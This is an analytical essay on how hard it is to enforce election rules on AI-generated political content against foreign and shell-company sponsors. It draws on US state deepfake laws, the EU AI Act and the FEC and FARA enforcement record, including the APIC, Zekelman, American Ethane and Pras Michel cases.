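# Foreign and shell actors in elections: what the enforcement record means for rules on AI-generated political content

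## Which rules govern AI-made election content and whom each can reach

AI election content is text, image, audio or video about a candidate or a vote that someone has generated or materially altered with artificial intelligence. The best-known form is the deepfake, an AI-made image, audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Since 2019, when Texas and California passed the first American laws on the subject, legislatures in many countries have banned deceptive AI content near elections or required labels on it. These laws are easiest to enforce against a maker or buyer whom a court can find and summon, such as a candidate's campaign or a local advertising agency. But the people behind a deepfake may live abroad or pay for it through a company that hides their identity.

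This difficulty in enforcing election law predates AI. The United States has required agents of foreign powers to register since 1938 and has banned foreign campaign money since 1966, and other countries have similar laws. Decades of cases under these laws show what happens when the person breaking the law is overseas or behind a front. The AI rules are too new to have much of a record, so these older cases are the closest thing to evidence of how well the AI rules will work.

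### One video, four countries

An invented case helps distinguish the parties. Nine days before an election in country D, a video appears in which the leading opposition candidate seems to admit taking a bribe that never happened. A freelancer in country A made it with an ordinary commercial AI tool. A company registered in country B paid the freelancer $1,500 and spent another $40,000 to run the video as an ad on a platform headquartered in country C. A million voters in D watch it.

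The sponsor is the person, company or state that orders or pays for political activity, whether or not its name appears. The company in B appears to be the sponsor, but it may be a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and exists to hold or pass on money. In that case the real sponsor is whoever funded it, and the company is an intermediary, a person or firm that stands between the sponsor and the public. Agencies, influencers and media companies can also be intermediaries, as can a straw donor, a person or company that gives someone else's money to a campaign in its own name.

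Attribution means establishing who is behind an account, a payment or a piece of content, to the standard of proof that the intended action requires. A platform may close an account on strong suspicion, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt against a particular defendant.

### Money, agency and content

Three families of rule could apply to the video, and each has a different trigger.

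Whether a ban on foreign money applies depends on who pays. US election law bars foreign nationals from giving or spending money in connection with an American election, and bars anyone from knowingly soliciting or accepting that money. The term "foreign national" covers foreign governments, parties and companies, and individuals who are not US citizens, US nationals or lawful permanent residents. The ban applies whatever the money buys, so it covers a truthful leaflet as well as a deepfake. If D has a ban this broad, the company in B has broken it.

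Registration laws cover anyone inside the country who does political work for a foreign principal, which in US law is the foreign government, party, company or person for whom an agent acts. The agent must register and disclose the work, but the work itself remains lawful. The principal has no duty to register. If the company in B had hired a public relations firm in D to place the clip, that firm would have had to register, but the freelancer, who never works in D, probably would not.

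Rules on AI election content apply according to whether AI made the content, whom it depicts, how close the election is and, often, whether the person responsible meant to deceive. The sponsor's nationality makes no difference. Different laws place the duty to comply on whoever pays for the content, whoever distributes it, the firm that supplies the AI tool or, in a few cases, the platform.

These families of rules overlap only in part. An honest label on the video would satisfy most American AI laws, but the foreign-money violation would remain. If a volunteer in A made the same clip for fun and posted it for free, with no paymaster or principal, only the AI rules could apply.

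### The AI rules in late 2026

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election-deepfake laws in June 2026. Of these, 28 require a disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even with one, writes Stefani Langehennig of the University of Denver in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon among the states with outright bans. By August, courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's laws, which left 29 of the 31 in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Ballotpedia, an election tracker, counts 33 states, up from 28 a year earlier, and notes that the laws of Massachusetts and Hawaii are no longer in effect (Ryan, *49 states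 have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, 2026).

The total will keep changing. In September a federal judge barred Montana from applying its law to one former legislator and his committee, MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reported. That month California extended a prohibition from January 2027 to 2031, according to *Newsom Signs Election Protection Laws Creating Felonies for Ballot Interference* (2026).

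Most state laws that have a time limit apply in the 90 days before an election. MultiState lists 30 days for Texas, 60 for certain elections in Montana, and in Colorado 60 before a primary and 90 before a general election. Maryland's ban applies all year. The required label may be a single sentence, such as California's for political committees, "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", which is recorded in WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to name the AI tool and give the date and time of creation. Those details would help investigators, but anyone with something to hide will leave them out.

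For the A-B-C-D video, it matters whom these laws can be used against. In most states, a candidate who appears in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for the ad to have it taken down, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The usual American remedy is therefore a suit against the payer, the party that a shell company conceals. Some states also have criminal penalties. Louisiana's law of June 2026 allows a fine of up to $2,000 and two years in prison when a missing label deceives voters or damages a candidate's reputation, but it does not cover candidates for federal office. Maryland's allows a $5,000 fine and five years in prison for a person who knowingly or recklessly makes, uses or spreads a deepfake, if further conditions about intent and harm are met.

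No federal statute fills the gaps. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers US campaign-finance law, chose in 2024 not to write new rules for AI and confirmed only that existing rules on misrepresentation apply whatever the technology. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* argues that the FEC's authority covers candidates and their agents but not foreign states or private firms abroad. That is a fair description of the misrepresentation provision, but it is too sweeping for the Act as a whole, which also contains the ban on foreign money. Federal election law forbids the company in B to pay for the video but has no rule against the video itself, which is a narrower and odder gap than the article suggests.

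The definitions in these laws also cause problems. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that during California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting to support claims of fraud. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, cite this report and argue that officials now worry more about fake evidence than about fake depictions of candidates. A law that covers only false depictions of candidates would not apply to the altered footage. They also object that a narrow definition of AI encourages people to switch tools, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. The objection to broad definitions is persuasive, but the objection to narrow ones matters less for foreign makers, who have little reason to study the statute.

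The European Union regulates AI tools and their professional users rather than elections. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers, which supply generative AI systems, to mark output in a machine-readable way, and requires deployers, who use the systems professionally, to disclose deepfakes. These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026 and extend to businesses outside the Union, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers places and events as well as people, so doctored footage of a vote count would qualify. A hobbyist is not a deployer, but a freelancer who makes deepfakes for regular income is, as the Romanian law firm bpv Grigorescu interprets the Act. If D were an EU member, the freelancer in A would therefore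 have to label the content. The maximum fine for an organisation is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

A separate EU regulation, on political advertising, allows sellers of advertising to serve only certain sponsors in the three months before a vote. Sponsors must declare that they are EU citizens, permanent residents with a right to vote, or legal persons established in the Union and free of foreign control. The rule covers consultancies, agencies and influencers as well as platforms, according to Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The company in B could buy its slots only by lying in its declaration, so the rule's effect depends largely on whether anybody checks.

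South Korea has one of the strictest rules in Asia. Since January 2024, its Public Official Election Act has forbidden anyone to make, edit or distribute realistic deepfakes for campaigning in the 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled. Before that period, such deepfakes are allowed if they are labeled. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won.

### Applying a law abroad and enforcing it there

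The EU and South Korea can each write a law that covers a freelancer in another country, but they may not be able to enforce it against that person. International law treats the power to legislate and the power to enforce separately. A state can apply its law to conduct abroad on several grounds, including that the conduct has effects at home. It cannot make arrests, conduct searches or seize property abroad without another state's help.

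The classic illustration is the 1926 collision between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish vessel on the high seas, which killed eight people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that it was entitled to do so. The same judgment held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless a rule permits it. Turkey did not need to act abroad, because the *Lotus* had sailed on to Constantinople with the officer aboard.

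The freelancer who made the deepfake is in A. D may make that work a crime because the video does its damage among D's voters, but D's police cannot search a flat in A. D can ask for extradition, but A will normally check whether the act is also a crime under its own law, and many states refuse to surrender their own citizens. If A's government ordered the video, the request is hopeless. If A refuses, D's remaining chance is that the freelancer one day travels to a more cooperative country, as the French officer did.

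To pursue the company in B, D first needs the company register, the bank statements and the name of the person who controls the account. It can request them formally through mutual legal assistance, by which one state asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. Such requests often take months, and the election is nine days away. B's register may not record the true owner, and a shell company costs little to dissolve and replace. D can fine the company in its absence and collect from any assets it has in D, but a careful sponsor will make sure it has none there.

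American states are worse placed than D because they have no foreign ministry. Louisiana leaves prosecution under its AI law to local district attorneys, who would have to send any request to B through the federal Justice Department. A candidate who sues privately cannot use mutual legal assistance.

The platform in C is easier to reach, if it sells advertising in D and keeps staff or money there. Platform-level enforcement is action by or against the service that carries content to voters, while origin-level enforcement is action against the sponsor, maker or agent. The platform also has information that D's police lack, particularly if it uses advertiser verification, which checks the identity and country of whoever buys a political ad. But D first needs a law that puts a duty on platforms. MultiState finds that state laws in America typically exempt them. California's AB 2655, by contrast,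 ordered large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. In August 2025 a federal court held that it conflicted with the national law shielding online services from liability for users' posts, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

Within D, the state can use all its powers but may have nobody to use them against. Most voters who forward the clip believe it, so a rule like Maryland's, which requires knowledge or recklessness, may not cover them. A local agency may have bought the slots, or a rival candidate may have gained from the video. If investigators can show that either took part, D can act against them without anyone else's permission.

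### What the maker has to fear

Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment* gave economists their standard way to think about such cases. Becker treated an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment, weighted by the probability of conviction. For a cross-border offence it helps to split that probability into the steps that a case must survive:

expected penalty = P(detected) × P(attributed) × P(within reach) × P(penalised) × size of penalty

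Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. P(attributed) is the chance that investigators identify the person, given that somebody has noticed the deepfake. P(within reach) is the chance that the state can then get hold of that person or their assets.

The numbers below are invented. They compare the freelancer in A with one who does the same job in D, and assume the penalty would be equivalent to a $20,000 loss for either of them, counting a fine and any time in prison.

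| | Maker in D | Maker in A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(detected) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(attributed) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| P(within reach) | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| P(penalised) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Size of penalty | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected penalty | $2,400 | $40 |

With a fee of $1,500, the job is a bad deal in D and an excellent one in A on these figures. The expected penalty is 60 times as high in D as in A. Attribution accounts for a factor of 3 and reach for a factor of 20.

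Because the terms multiply, improving one does little while another stays close to zero. Perfect detection would raise the foreign maker's expected penalty from $40 to $80. To raise it to the domestic maker's $2,400 through severity alone, D would need a penalty of $1.2 million, which no freelancer could pay. Becker's analysis also suggests that, if offenders like risk, raising the probability of conviction deters them more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. Legislatures can raise the maximum sentence far more easily than they can change any of the four probabilities.

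The formula is only approximate. People act on the risk they perceive, and few freelancers know the actual risk. A foreign intelligence officer draws a salary and may regard an indictment in D as a professional honor. D can collect no more from a shell company than the company has in its bank account. Some sanctions don't depend on the third term. For example, a platform can close an account without knowing which country its owner is in. That penalty is small, but the owner is much more likely to face it.

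### What enforcement records can and cannot show

None of these probabilities is directly observable. We have a list of cases, which contains only the violations that somebody detected and decided to pursue. If a country with a deepfake ban has brought four cases, there could have been eight violations, if one in two led to a case, or 400, if one in a hundred did.

A short list of cases could therefore mean that people obey the law because they accept it, that they obey it because they fear the penalty, or that they break it undetected. Only evidence from outside the enforcement system can distinguish between these explanations. In September 2025 leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology firm, described a network of AI-generated personas, and one dossier listed 117 members of the US Congress as targets, according to The Regulatory Review. The public learned of the network through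 the leak, without a prosecution. One instance can't show how common such operations are, but it does show that they can exist without an enforcement case.

Independent counts also have limits. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, had identified at least 164 ads in that election cycle that were created or enhanced with AI, with almost $80 million of spending behind them. About seven in ten carried no AI disclosure. Langehennig warns against counting each of these as a violation, because the count includes uses of AI that impersonate nobody and does not establish how many ads broke a law. A count of advertisements also misses foreign deepfakes that people post for free.

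The listed cases are not typical either. Prosecutors choose cases they can win, which tend to involve domestic defendants, payments that left a paper trail and intermediaries who talked. A rise in cases may mean more violations or only more investigators. The AI laws are also new. Most states that have them passed them in 2024 or later, and Maryland's ban took effect only on 1 June 2026, so an absence of cases under these laws means almost nothing yet.

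Enforcement records are much better evidence about what happens after detection. The file usually shows how far the case went, including whether investigators named the sponsor, whether a foreign government answered the request for bank records, and whether anyone paid the fine. This allows a rough estimate of the later terms of the formula, even where the first is unknown. The US record on foreign campaign money is the longest of its kind, and many of its cases depend on the same device as the company in B.

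## Foreign money sent through companies and straw donors: the US campaign finance record

Two provisions of US election law apply to a sponsor who pays through someone else. The first, section 30121 of title 52 of the US Code, bans giving, spending, soliciting or accepting foreign money. It covers federal, state and local elections, and applies to direct and indirect gifts of money or any "other thing of value". The second, section 30122, bars people of any nationality from making a contribution in another person's name. It also bars knowingly lending one's name for such a contribution or knowingly accepting one.

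A foreign businessman who gives an American $5,000 to donate breaks both sections. An American investor who donates through a newly formed company to avoid publicity may break the second but not the first. The two donations look the same on a campaign's disclosure report because both are listed under an American donor.

The ban on foreign money has survived constitutional challenge, unlike some AI content laws. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court in Washington held that the government has a compelling interest in limiting foreign influence over democratic self-government, and the Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 2012. The court did not read the ban as covering pure issue advocacy, so a foreign-funded AI video about immigration that mentions no candidate would probably be lawful under section 30121.

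### What a recipient has to know

Under the Commission's regulations a campaign is liable for taking foreign money only if it did so knowingly. Any one of three levels of knowledge is enough:

- The recipient actually knows that the money comes from a foreign national.
- The recipient is aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that this is substantially probable.
- The recipient is aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask, and fails to make a reasonable inquiry.

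The FEC's *Report to the Committees on Appropriations on Enforcing the Foreign National Prohibition* (2018) lists four facts that should prompt questions: a foreign passport, a foreign address, a check or transfer from a foreign bank, and residence abroad. A campaign that sees one of these can protect itself by obtaining a copy of the donor's current US passport.

These checks work against a foreigner who donates openly, but they do little against one who gives through a Delaware company with a bank account in Chicago, because none of the four facts would appear. Straw donors can also get past the checks, since they can even supply the passport.

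### When a foreign-owned company may donate

A foreign-owned American company may spend money on politics if it meets three conditions, which the Commission has developed over several decades. The company must be organized under US law and have its principal place of business in the United States. No foreign national may take part in the decision to spend. The money must come from the company's American operations.

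Under the second part, no foreign director or officer of the company or its parent may participate "in any way" in the decision, according to a 1989 advisory opinion that the FEC (2022) quotes in a later case. Foreign nationals also may not choose who makes it. The American subsidiary of Transurban, a foreign toll-road operator, broke the rule because its parent's board had discussed whether the subsidiary should continue its donations policy. Skyway Concession Company broke it because its foreign chief executive vetted requests and signed the checks.

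Citgo, a Houston oil refiner owned by Venezuela's state oil company, gave $500,000 to Donald Trump's 2017 inaugural committee. The foreign-money ban has covered inaugural committees since 2002, but a gift of this kind is lawful if the money came from sales in America and only Americans made the decision. The committee's public filing does not show whether either condition was met, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the gift was lawful.

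The company in B from the invented case is foreign, so it fails the first part of the test. Its owner could get around this by registering a new company in Delaware. The result would then depend on who made the decision and where the money came from, which investigators can establish only from emails, bank statements and testimony.

### From complaint to penalty

The Commission has exclusive authority over civil enforcement, while the Justice Department prosecutes violations that are knowing and willful. A civil case, which the Commission calls a Matter Under Review or MUR, goes through these steps:

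1. Anyone may file a complaint. Cases also begin with the Commission's own audits, referrals from other agencies, and people who report themselves.
2. The Commission notifies the accused, who may reply in writing. Its lawyers, in the Office of General Counsel, then recommend what to do.
3. The commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that a violation occurred. Four votes are needed to open an investigation, and four to authorize subpoenas.
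4. With four more votes, the Commission can negotiate a settlement, called a conciliation agreement, which usually includes a civil penalty. It may do this before or after voting that there is probable cause. Penalties tend to be lower before, and every settlement in the FEC's 2018 report came at that earlier stage.
5. If negotiations fail after a probable-cause finding, four commissioners can vote to sue in federal court. The Commission cannot impose a penalty of this kind on its own authority.

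The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission* explains that four votes can be hard to find even at full strength, because the Commission's six members must come from more than one party. A vacancy makes it harder, because four votes are still required. In the first case below, a 3–2 vote to proceed failed.

The FEC can compel a party that refuses to settle only by suing it. This limits enforcement against state-run operations, because foreign states are presumptively immune from suit in American courts, as a commissioner noted in a statement published by the FEC. If a foreign ministry ignores the Commission's letters, the Commission probably has no further civil recourse.

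### Two companies that gave in their own names

American Pacific International Capital (APIC) is a California corporation with a foreign parent. In 2015 the parent's majority owners were Gordon Tang and his wife, Huaidan Chen, Chinese nationals who both sat on APIC's board. Another board member, Neil Bush, was raising money for Right to Rise USA, a super PAC supporting his brother Jeb's presidential campaign. (Super PACs may accept unlimited sums but may not give to candidates.) Neil Bush raised the idea of a donation with Tang in Singapore that February and followed up by email. Tang had Huaidan Chen reply to Wilson Chen, APIC's American executive director, that "Gordon wants you to follow up this matter." APIC gave the super PAC $1 million in March and $300,000 in June.

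The settlements published by the FEC (2019) draw heavily on those emails. APIC's side said that it had relied on a legal memo from the super PAC's lawyer, that Wilson Chen alone had made the decision, and that the money was earned in America. The Commission did not find the violation knowing and willful, but Tang's part in the decision was enough to establish a violation. The company and its three executives agreed to pay a $550,000 penalty, and Right to Rise agreed to pay $390,000.

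According to The Intercept's *Intercept Investigation Leads to Record Fines Over Foreign Campaign Contributions* (2019), the case began with the outlet's 2016 series on the donations. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint that August. The votes listed in the FEC's *MUR #7122* suggest that the case could easily have stopped. After the 3–2 vote failed, the same findings against APIC passed 5–0 in March 2017, once the commissioners voted on the legal analysis separately. On 11 October 2018 the four remaining commissioners split 2–2 over Right to Rise. Steven Walther and Ellen Weintraub voted in favor, and Caroline Hunter and Matthew Petersen against, according to the FEC's *Certification for MUR 7122* (2018). That same day all four backed a version that cited the regulation, which has a knowledge requirement, as well as the statute, which doesn't. This change probably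 won over Hunter and Petersen, although the accompanying legal analysis had changed too.

The Zekelman case has similar facts. Barry Zekelman, a Canadian, is chief executive and part-owner of Zekelman Industries, an Illinois-based steel company. In 2018 its Pennsylvania subsidiary Wheatland Tube gave $1.75 million in three payments to America First Action, a super PAC supporting President Trump. In May 2019 the *New York Times* described Zekelman's role in the donations, and the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint within days.

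Zekelman acknowledged in a sworn declaration that he had discussed the contributions with Wheatland's American president, Mickey McNamara. McNamara said he had then exercised "independent judgment". The Commission answered that the test is whether a foreign national took part in the decision, not who had the final say. In the FEC's *Second General Counsel's Report*, the Commission's lawyers considered the two men's declarations sufficient proof and recommended a settlement without further investigation. Without those admissions and the newspaper interview, the lawyers would have had to prove what two executives of the same group had said to each other.

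All six commissioners in the FEC's *MUR #7613* supported a finding against the companies, but they disagreed about the super PAC, America First Action. In July 2021 one motion combined the finding against the companies with a finding against the super PAC, and another combined it with clearing the super PAC. Both failed 3–3. A third motion left the super PAC out and passed 6–0. In April 2022 the Commission accepted a $975,000 settlement by 5–1 and took no further action against the super PAC, the lawyer who had suggested donating, or Zekelman himself.

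The $975,000 penalty was the largest ever for a violation of the foreign-money ban, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *FEC Issues Record-Breaking Fine in CLC Foreign National Contribution Complaint*. The violation may have cost Wheatland less than that, because the agreement required America First Action to either refund the $1.75 million donation or surrender it, according to WFMJ's *Wheatland Tube, parent firm, CEO agree to $975K penalty for $1.7M donation*. A refund would have returned the money to Wheatland more than three years after the election it was meant to influence.

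Both companies gave under their own names, and both said that lawyers' advice had led them to think the gift was legal. The Commission therefore had most of the evidence before it began investigating. A sponsor who knows the payment is illegal is unlikely to put the instruction in an email or describe it to a reporter.

### American Ethane and the source of the money

The American Ethane case concerned the source of a company's political donations. John Houghtaling, an American, and three Russian investors founded the company in New Orleans in 2014 to export ethane, mainly to China. By 2018, three Russian nationals owned 88% of it. In the 2018 election cycle, it gave $36,200 to federal candidates and committees, $15,000 to a state political committee and $15,000 to a super PAC. The complaint about these donations relied on press reports, according to Mother Jones' *Russians Used a US Firm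 to Funnel Funds to GOP in 2018* (2022).

In 2019 the Commission voted 4–0 to investigate. Its lawyers traced the $66,200 to loans from foreign companies that ultimately belonged to Russians, and found that American Ethane had no American income. They concluded that the company had failed the third part of the test and recommended a settlement for breaking the foreign-money ban.

That settlement failed on a 3–3 vote. In their October 2022 *Statement of Reasons*, Broussard and Weintraub wrote that decades of precedent required contributions to come from domestic earnings. Transurban, for instance, had broken the rule partly because its subsidiary had no American revenue. They added that a company whose foreign owners are individuals should not have more freedom than one with a foreign corporate parent.

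According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The FEC is Allowing Foreign Money to Influence Our Elections*, their Republican colleagues regarded the money as an investment in an American company, which was then entitled to spend it. The Center opposes this reading, but it responds to a real problem. Young companies often operate on their investors' money for years. If that money never becomes the company's own for political purposes, a start-up with a few foreign investors may be unable to donate, even if Americans make every decision.

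But the investment reading would make the third part of the test almost useless against shell companies. A shell has no earnings, so whatever it donates must have come from an owner or a lender. Under this reading, a foreign sponsor could put $1 million into a new Delaware company as capital, appoint an American to run it and wait for a donation. The law would still bar the sponsor from discussing the donation, but the American manager may not need to be told what the money is for. The staff's position therefore seems better, although the start-up problem may justify a narrow exception.

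After the deadlock, a motion to dismiss the foreign-money allegations also failed 3–3, so the case stayed open. The commissioners later agreed, 5–0, on a settlement for violating a different rule, the ban on corporations giving directly to candidates. The penalty was $9,500, according to the FEC's *MUR #7491*. At the rate Zekelman's companies paid, it would have been about $37,000.

### The companies that appeared from nowhere

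In the first elections after *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed corporations to spend independently on elections, several little-known companies gave large sums to super PACs. One was W Spann LLC, which a Boston lawyer formed in March 2011. The next month it gave $1 million to a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney, and in July it dissolved. When the press asked who was behind it, Edward Conard, a former executive at Romney's old firm Bain Capital, said he was.

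The Campaign Legal Center and Democracy 21 filed complaints arguing that W Spann and similar companies were straw donors under section 30122. The Commission's lawyers recommended proceeding in several of the cases. In 2016 the commissioners split 3–3 and closed them without an investigation, as Midpage's *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission* (2018) summarizes.

The three Republicans thought it unfair to punish people under an interpretation that the Commission had never announced, particularly where the law restricts political speech. Corporations could not make such contributions before 2010, so there was no precedent for when a small company's gift would count as its owner's. They also disagreed with the staff about the statute. In their reading, a company that gives its own money is the true donor, even if one person owns it. For future cases, they proposed to ask whether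 someone had deliberately funneled money through the company to evade disclosure. A federal court upheld the dismissals in 2018 as a reasonable use of prosecutorial discretion, and an appeals court affirmed the ruling in 2020.

The fair-notice argument was reasonable for 2011, but it has weakened with each election since. The purpose test is a more lasting obstacle because it depends on what the owner intended. Evidence of intent is usually in private messages and bank transfers, which the Commission can demand only after four members have voted to investigate. A complainant who knows only that a company appeared, gave $1 million and vanished may have no such evidence. Conard was an American and did not give foreign money, but a foreign sponsor could have used the same method and would have had no reason to come forward.

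Dismissals can also be unanimous rather than the result of a party-line split. In a case about ECN Capital Corp., the staff recommended dropping certain allegations of foreign contributions, and all the commissioners agreed, according to Trainor and Dickerson in *Statement of Reasons*.

### The criminal case: Pras Michel and Jho Low

The best-known criminal case involves concealment and much larger sums. US prosecutors accuse Jho Low, a Malaysian financier, of helping to steal billions of dollars from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. According to the 2019 indictment, Low sent about $21.6 million from foreign accounts in 2012 to Prakazrel "Pras" Michel, an American member of the hip-hop group the Fugees, so that some of it could go into that year's presidential election. Michel passed about $865,000 to about 20 straw donors, who gave it in their own names to support President Obama's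 campaign. He also directed more than $1 million to a super PAC.

In 2017, Michel joined a covert effort to persuade the Trump administration to drop its investigation of Low and to send a Chinese dissident back to China. In April 2023 a jury convicted Michel on all ten counts, including conspiracy over the campaign money, witness tampering, and acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign power. In November 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Prosecutors had charged Low in the same indictment, but he was abroad and never stood trial with Michel.

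Investigators were already following Low's money because of 1MDB. They could use grand-jury subpoenas and search warrants and put pressure on the straw donors. Even so, the verdict came more than ten years after the donations, and the sentence fell only on the American intermediary.

### How the cases compare

| Case | How it came to light | Money moved | Complaint or charge to outcome | Penalty | Penalty as share of money moved |
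| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APIC | Press investigation | $1,300,000 | 2.6 years | $550,000 | 42% |
| Right to Rise, which received APIC's money | Press investigation | $1,300,000 | 2.6 years | $390,000 | 30% |
| Zekelman and Wheatland Tube | Newspaper article | $1,750,000 | 2.9 years | $975,000 | 56% |
| American Ethane | Press reports | $66,200 | 4.0 years | $9,500 | 14% |
| W Spann LLC | Press reports, then the donor came forward | $1,000,000 | About 4.5 years | None | 0% |
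| Michel | Federal inquiries into Low's money | About $2 million of the $21.6 million received | 4 years to verdict | 14 years in prison | Not comparable |

Journalists found every civil case in the table. They could do so partly because super PACs have to publish their donors' names, so a reporter could start from the name of an unfamiliar company and look for its owners. This route has gaps. A super PAC may list a tax-exempt organization whose own donors are generally not public, as the GAO's *Campaign Finance* (2020) points out. (The GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

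The Commission also learns of violations through audits and self-reports, and in both of these cases the money was again in accounts that somebody could check. Its 2018 report describes an audit that uncovered $100,000 from a Mexican company controlled by a Texas congressional candidate and his family. That case ended in $62,500 in penalties. INVISTA, a Luxembourg-based manufacturer, reported itself for $26,800 in donations to state and local committees and paid $4,700, or 18% of that amount.

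For violations that are not knowing and willful, the statute caps the civil penalty at the larger of the amount involved and a fixed sum, now above $20,000. The penalties on donors in the table were well under that cap. At APIC's or Zekelman's rate, a donor certain to be caught would have paid an extra 42 to 56 cents for each dollar given, some years after the election. A company with millions at stake in trade policy could accept that, so the civil penalties probably deter careful companies mainly through legal fees and bad publicity.

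The companies that paid also had assets or business in the United States to protect, such as steel plants, an export business or family assets in Texas, so P(within reach) in the formula above was close to 1. The table therefore doesn't show how often the Commission could collect from a sponsor with no American assets. Even when it could collect, the Commission may not investigate often. Weintraub, who wanted more enforcement, called the APIC case an "all-too-rare" investigation in her *Statement of Reasons*.

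### Nineteen months without a quorum

The Commission could not hold an enforcement vote from May 2025 through the midterm elections of November 2026. Two Republican commissioners had resigned and President Trump had fired Weintraub, which left three members, too few to hold one. A third Republican, Trey Trainor, left five months later to run for Congress. The two remaining Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, could still oversee the publication of finance reports and the flagging of excessive contributions, but they could not open an investigation or approve a settlement.

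By December 2026 the Commission had more than 300 enforcement matters pending, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). It had also lost many experienced staff. The Commission has recovered from a large backlog before. *Election Commission Regains Quorum and Resumes Full Duties* (Government Executive, 2020) reported 446 matters when an earlier loss of quorum ended in December 2020, although the two counts may not cover the same things.

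That earlier lapse delayed the Zekelman case. The staff finished their first report on 14 February 2020, when the Commission had no quorum, and the commissioners did not vote on it until July 2021. For a donation made early in an election cycle, a similar delay can use up much of the five years.

Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee advanced them on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was expected to confirm them on the evening of 7 December, along with more than 100 other nominees. Before that vote, the watchdog group Issue One already treated the quorum as restored in its statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*.

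Confirmation would give the Commission four members, two from each side. Every enforcement vote would then have to be unanimous, so any one member could block a case. A Commission of that size can still resolve cases, as it did in 2018 when it split 2–2 over Right to Rise but eventually settled the case.

### What carries over to AI content

The foreign-money ban applies whatever the money buys, so the Commission can act on a foreign payment for AI election content without an AI rule. Suppose country D is the United States and the company in B spends $40,000 to run its deepfake of a candidate as an ad. That payment leaves a bank transfer, an invoice and an advertising account, and the platform may have checked the buyer's identity. If the sponsor used an American company as a front, investigators could ask the same questions about it as they did about American Ethane. They might not get answers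 before the five years ran out, and would almost certainly not get them before the election.

If the sponsor's employees post the same video from ordinary accounts, no super PAC reports a donor, and no treasurer has to ask about the donor's passport. The sponsor may still have paid the freelancer $1,500, but that payment can move between foreign accounts, which an American subpoena can't directly reach. Journalists would have to start with the video itself, which is much harder to trace than a company named in a public filing.

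The law also treats unpaid work more leniently. The Commission found no violation when the British singer Elton John performed without pay at a campaign fundraiser, or when a foreign intern did online research and translation for a party committee. In the intern's case, it said a volunteer's services were not a contribution. Neither case involved AI or deception, so they are weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a foreigner who makes deepfakes for free. But such a person could argue that they had given nothing of value.

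AI widens this gap by making political content cheaper to produce. The civil penalties in these cases rose and fell with the amount of money moved, which made some sense when a foreign sponsor needed a large budget to reach many voters. But a deepfake that costs $1,500 can reach a million people if viewers share it. The penalty for a first, unwitting violation of that size would be capped at the fixed sum of a little over $20,000, and the Commission would still need four votes to open the case.

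## Registering and prosecuting foreign agents in the United States

A foreign sponsor can try to influence an American election without giving money to any campaign, by hiring people in the United States to speak for it. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires these agents to register, disclose what they do and label what they publish. Congress hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter foreign propagandists, according to FARA.us, a reference site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale.

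### Who has to register

Suppose country D in the invented case is the United States, and the company in B, a foreign principal, hires a public relations firm in Ohio to place its deepfake on American websites. Using an American shell company as an intermediary would not necessarily let the firm avoid registering under FARA. King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century* explains that the law also covers someone who acts for an American organization that a foreign principal supervises or funds. As written, this is stricter than the campaign finance rules, under which the commissioners could not agree whether American Ethane's foreign loans counted as foreign money.

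The Ohio firm is an agent if it acts at the company's order or request, or under the company's direction or control, even if it isn't paid. "Request" is the loosest of these terms, and in 1982 a federal appeals court read it as something between a command and a plea. Someone who repeats a foreign government's arguments unprompted is not an agent.

The agent must also do a covered kind of work within the United States, such as trying to influence officials or the public on American policy, handling publicity, or raising or spending money for the principal. Placing the deepfake would count as publicity work whatever the video was about.

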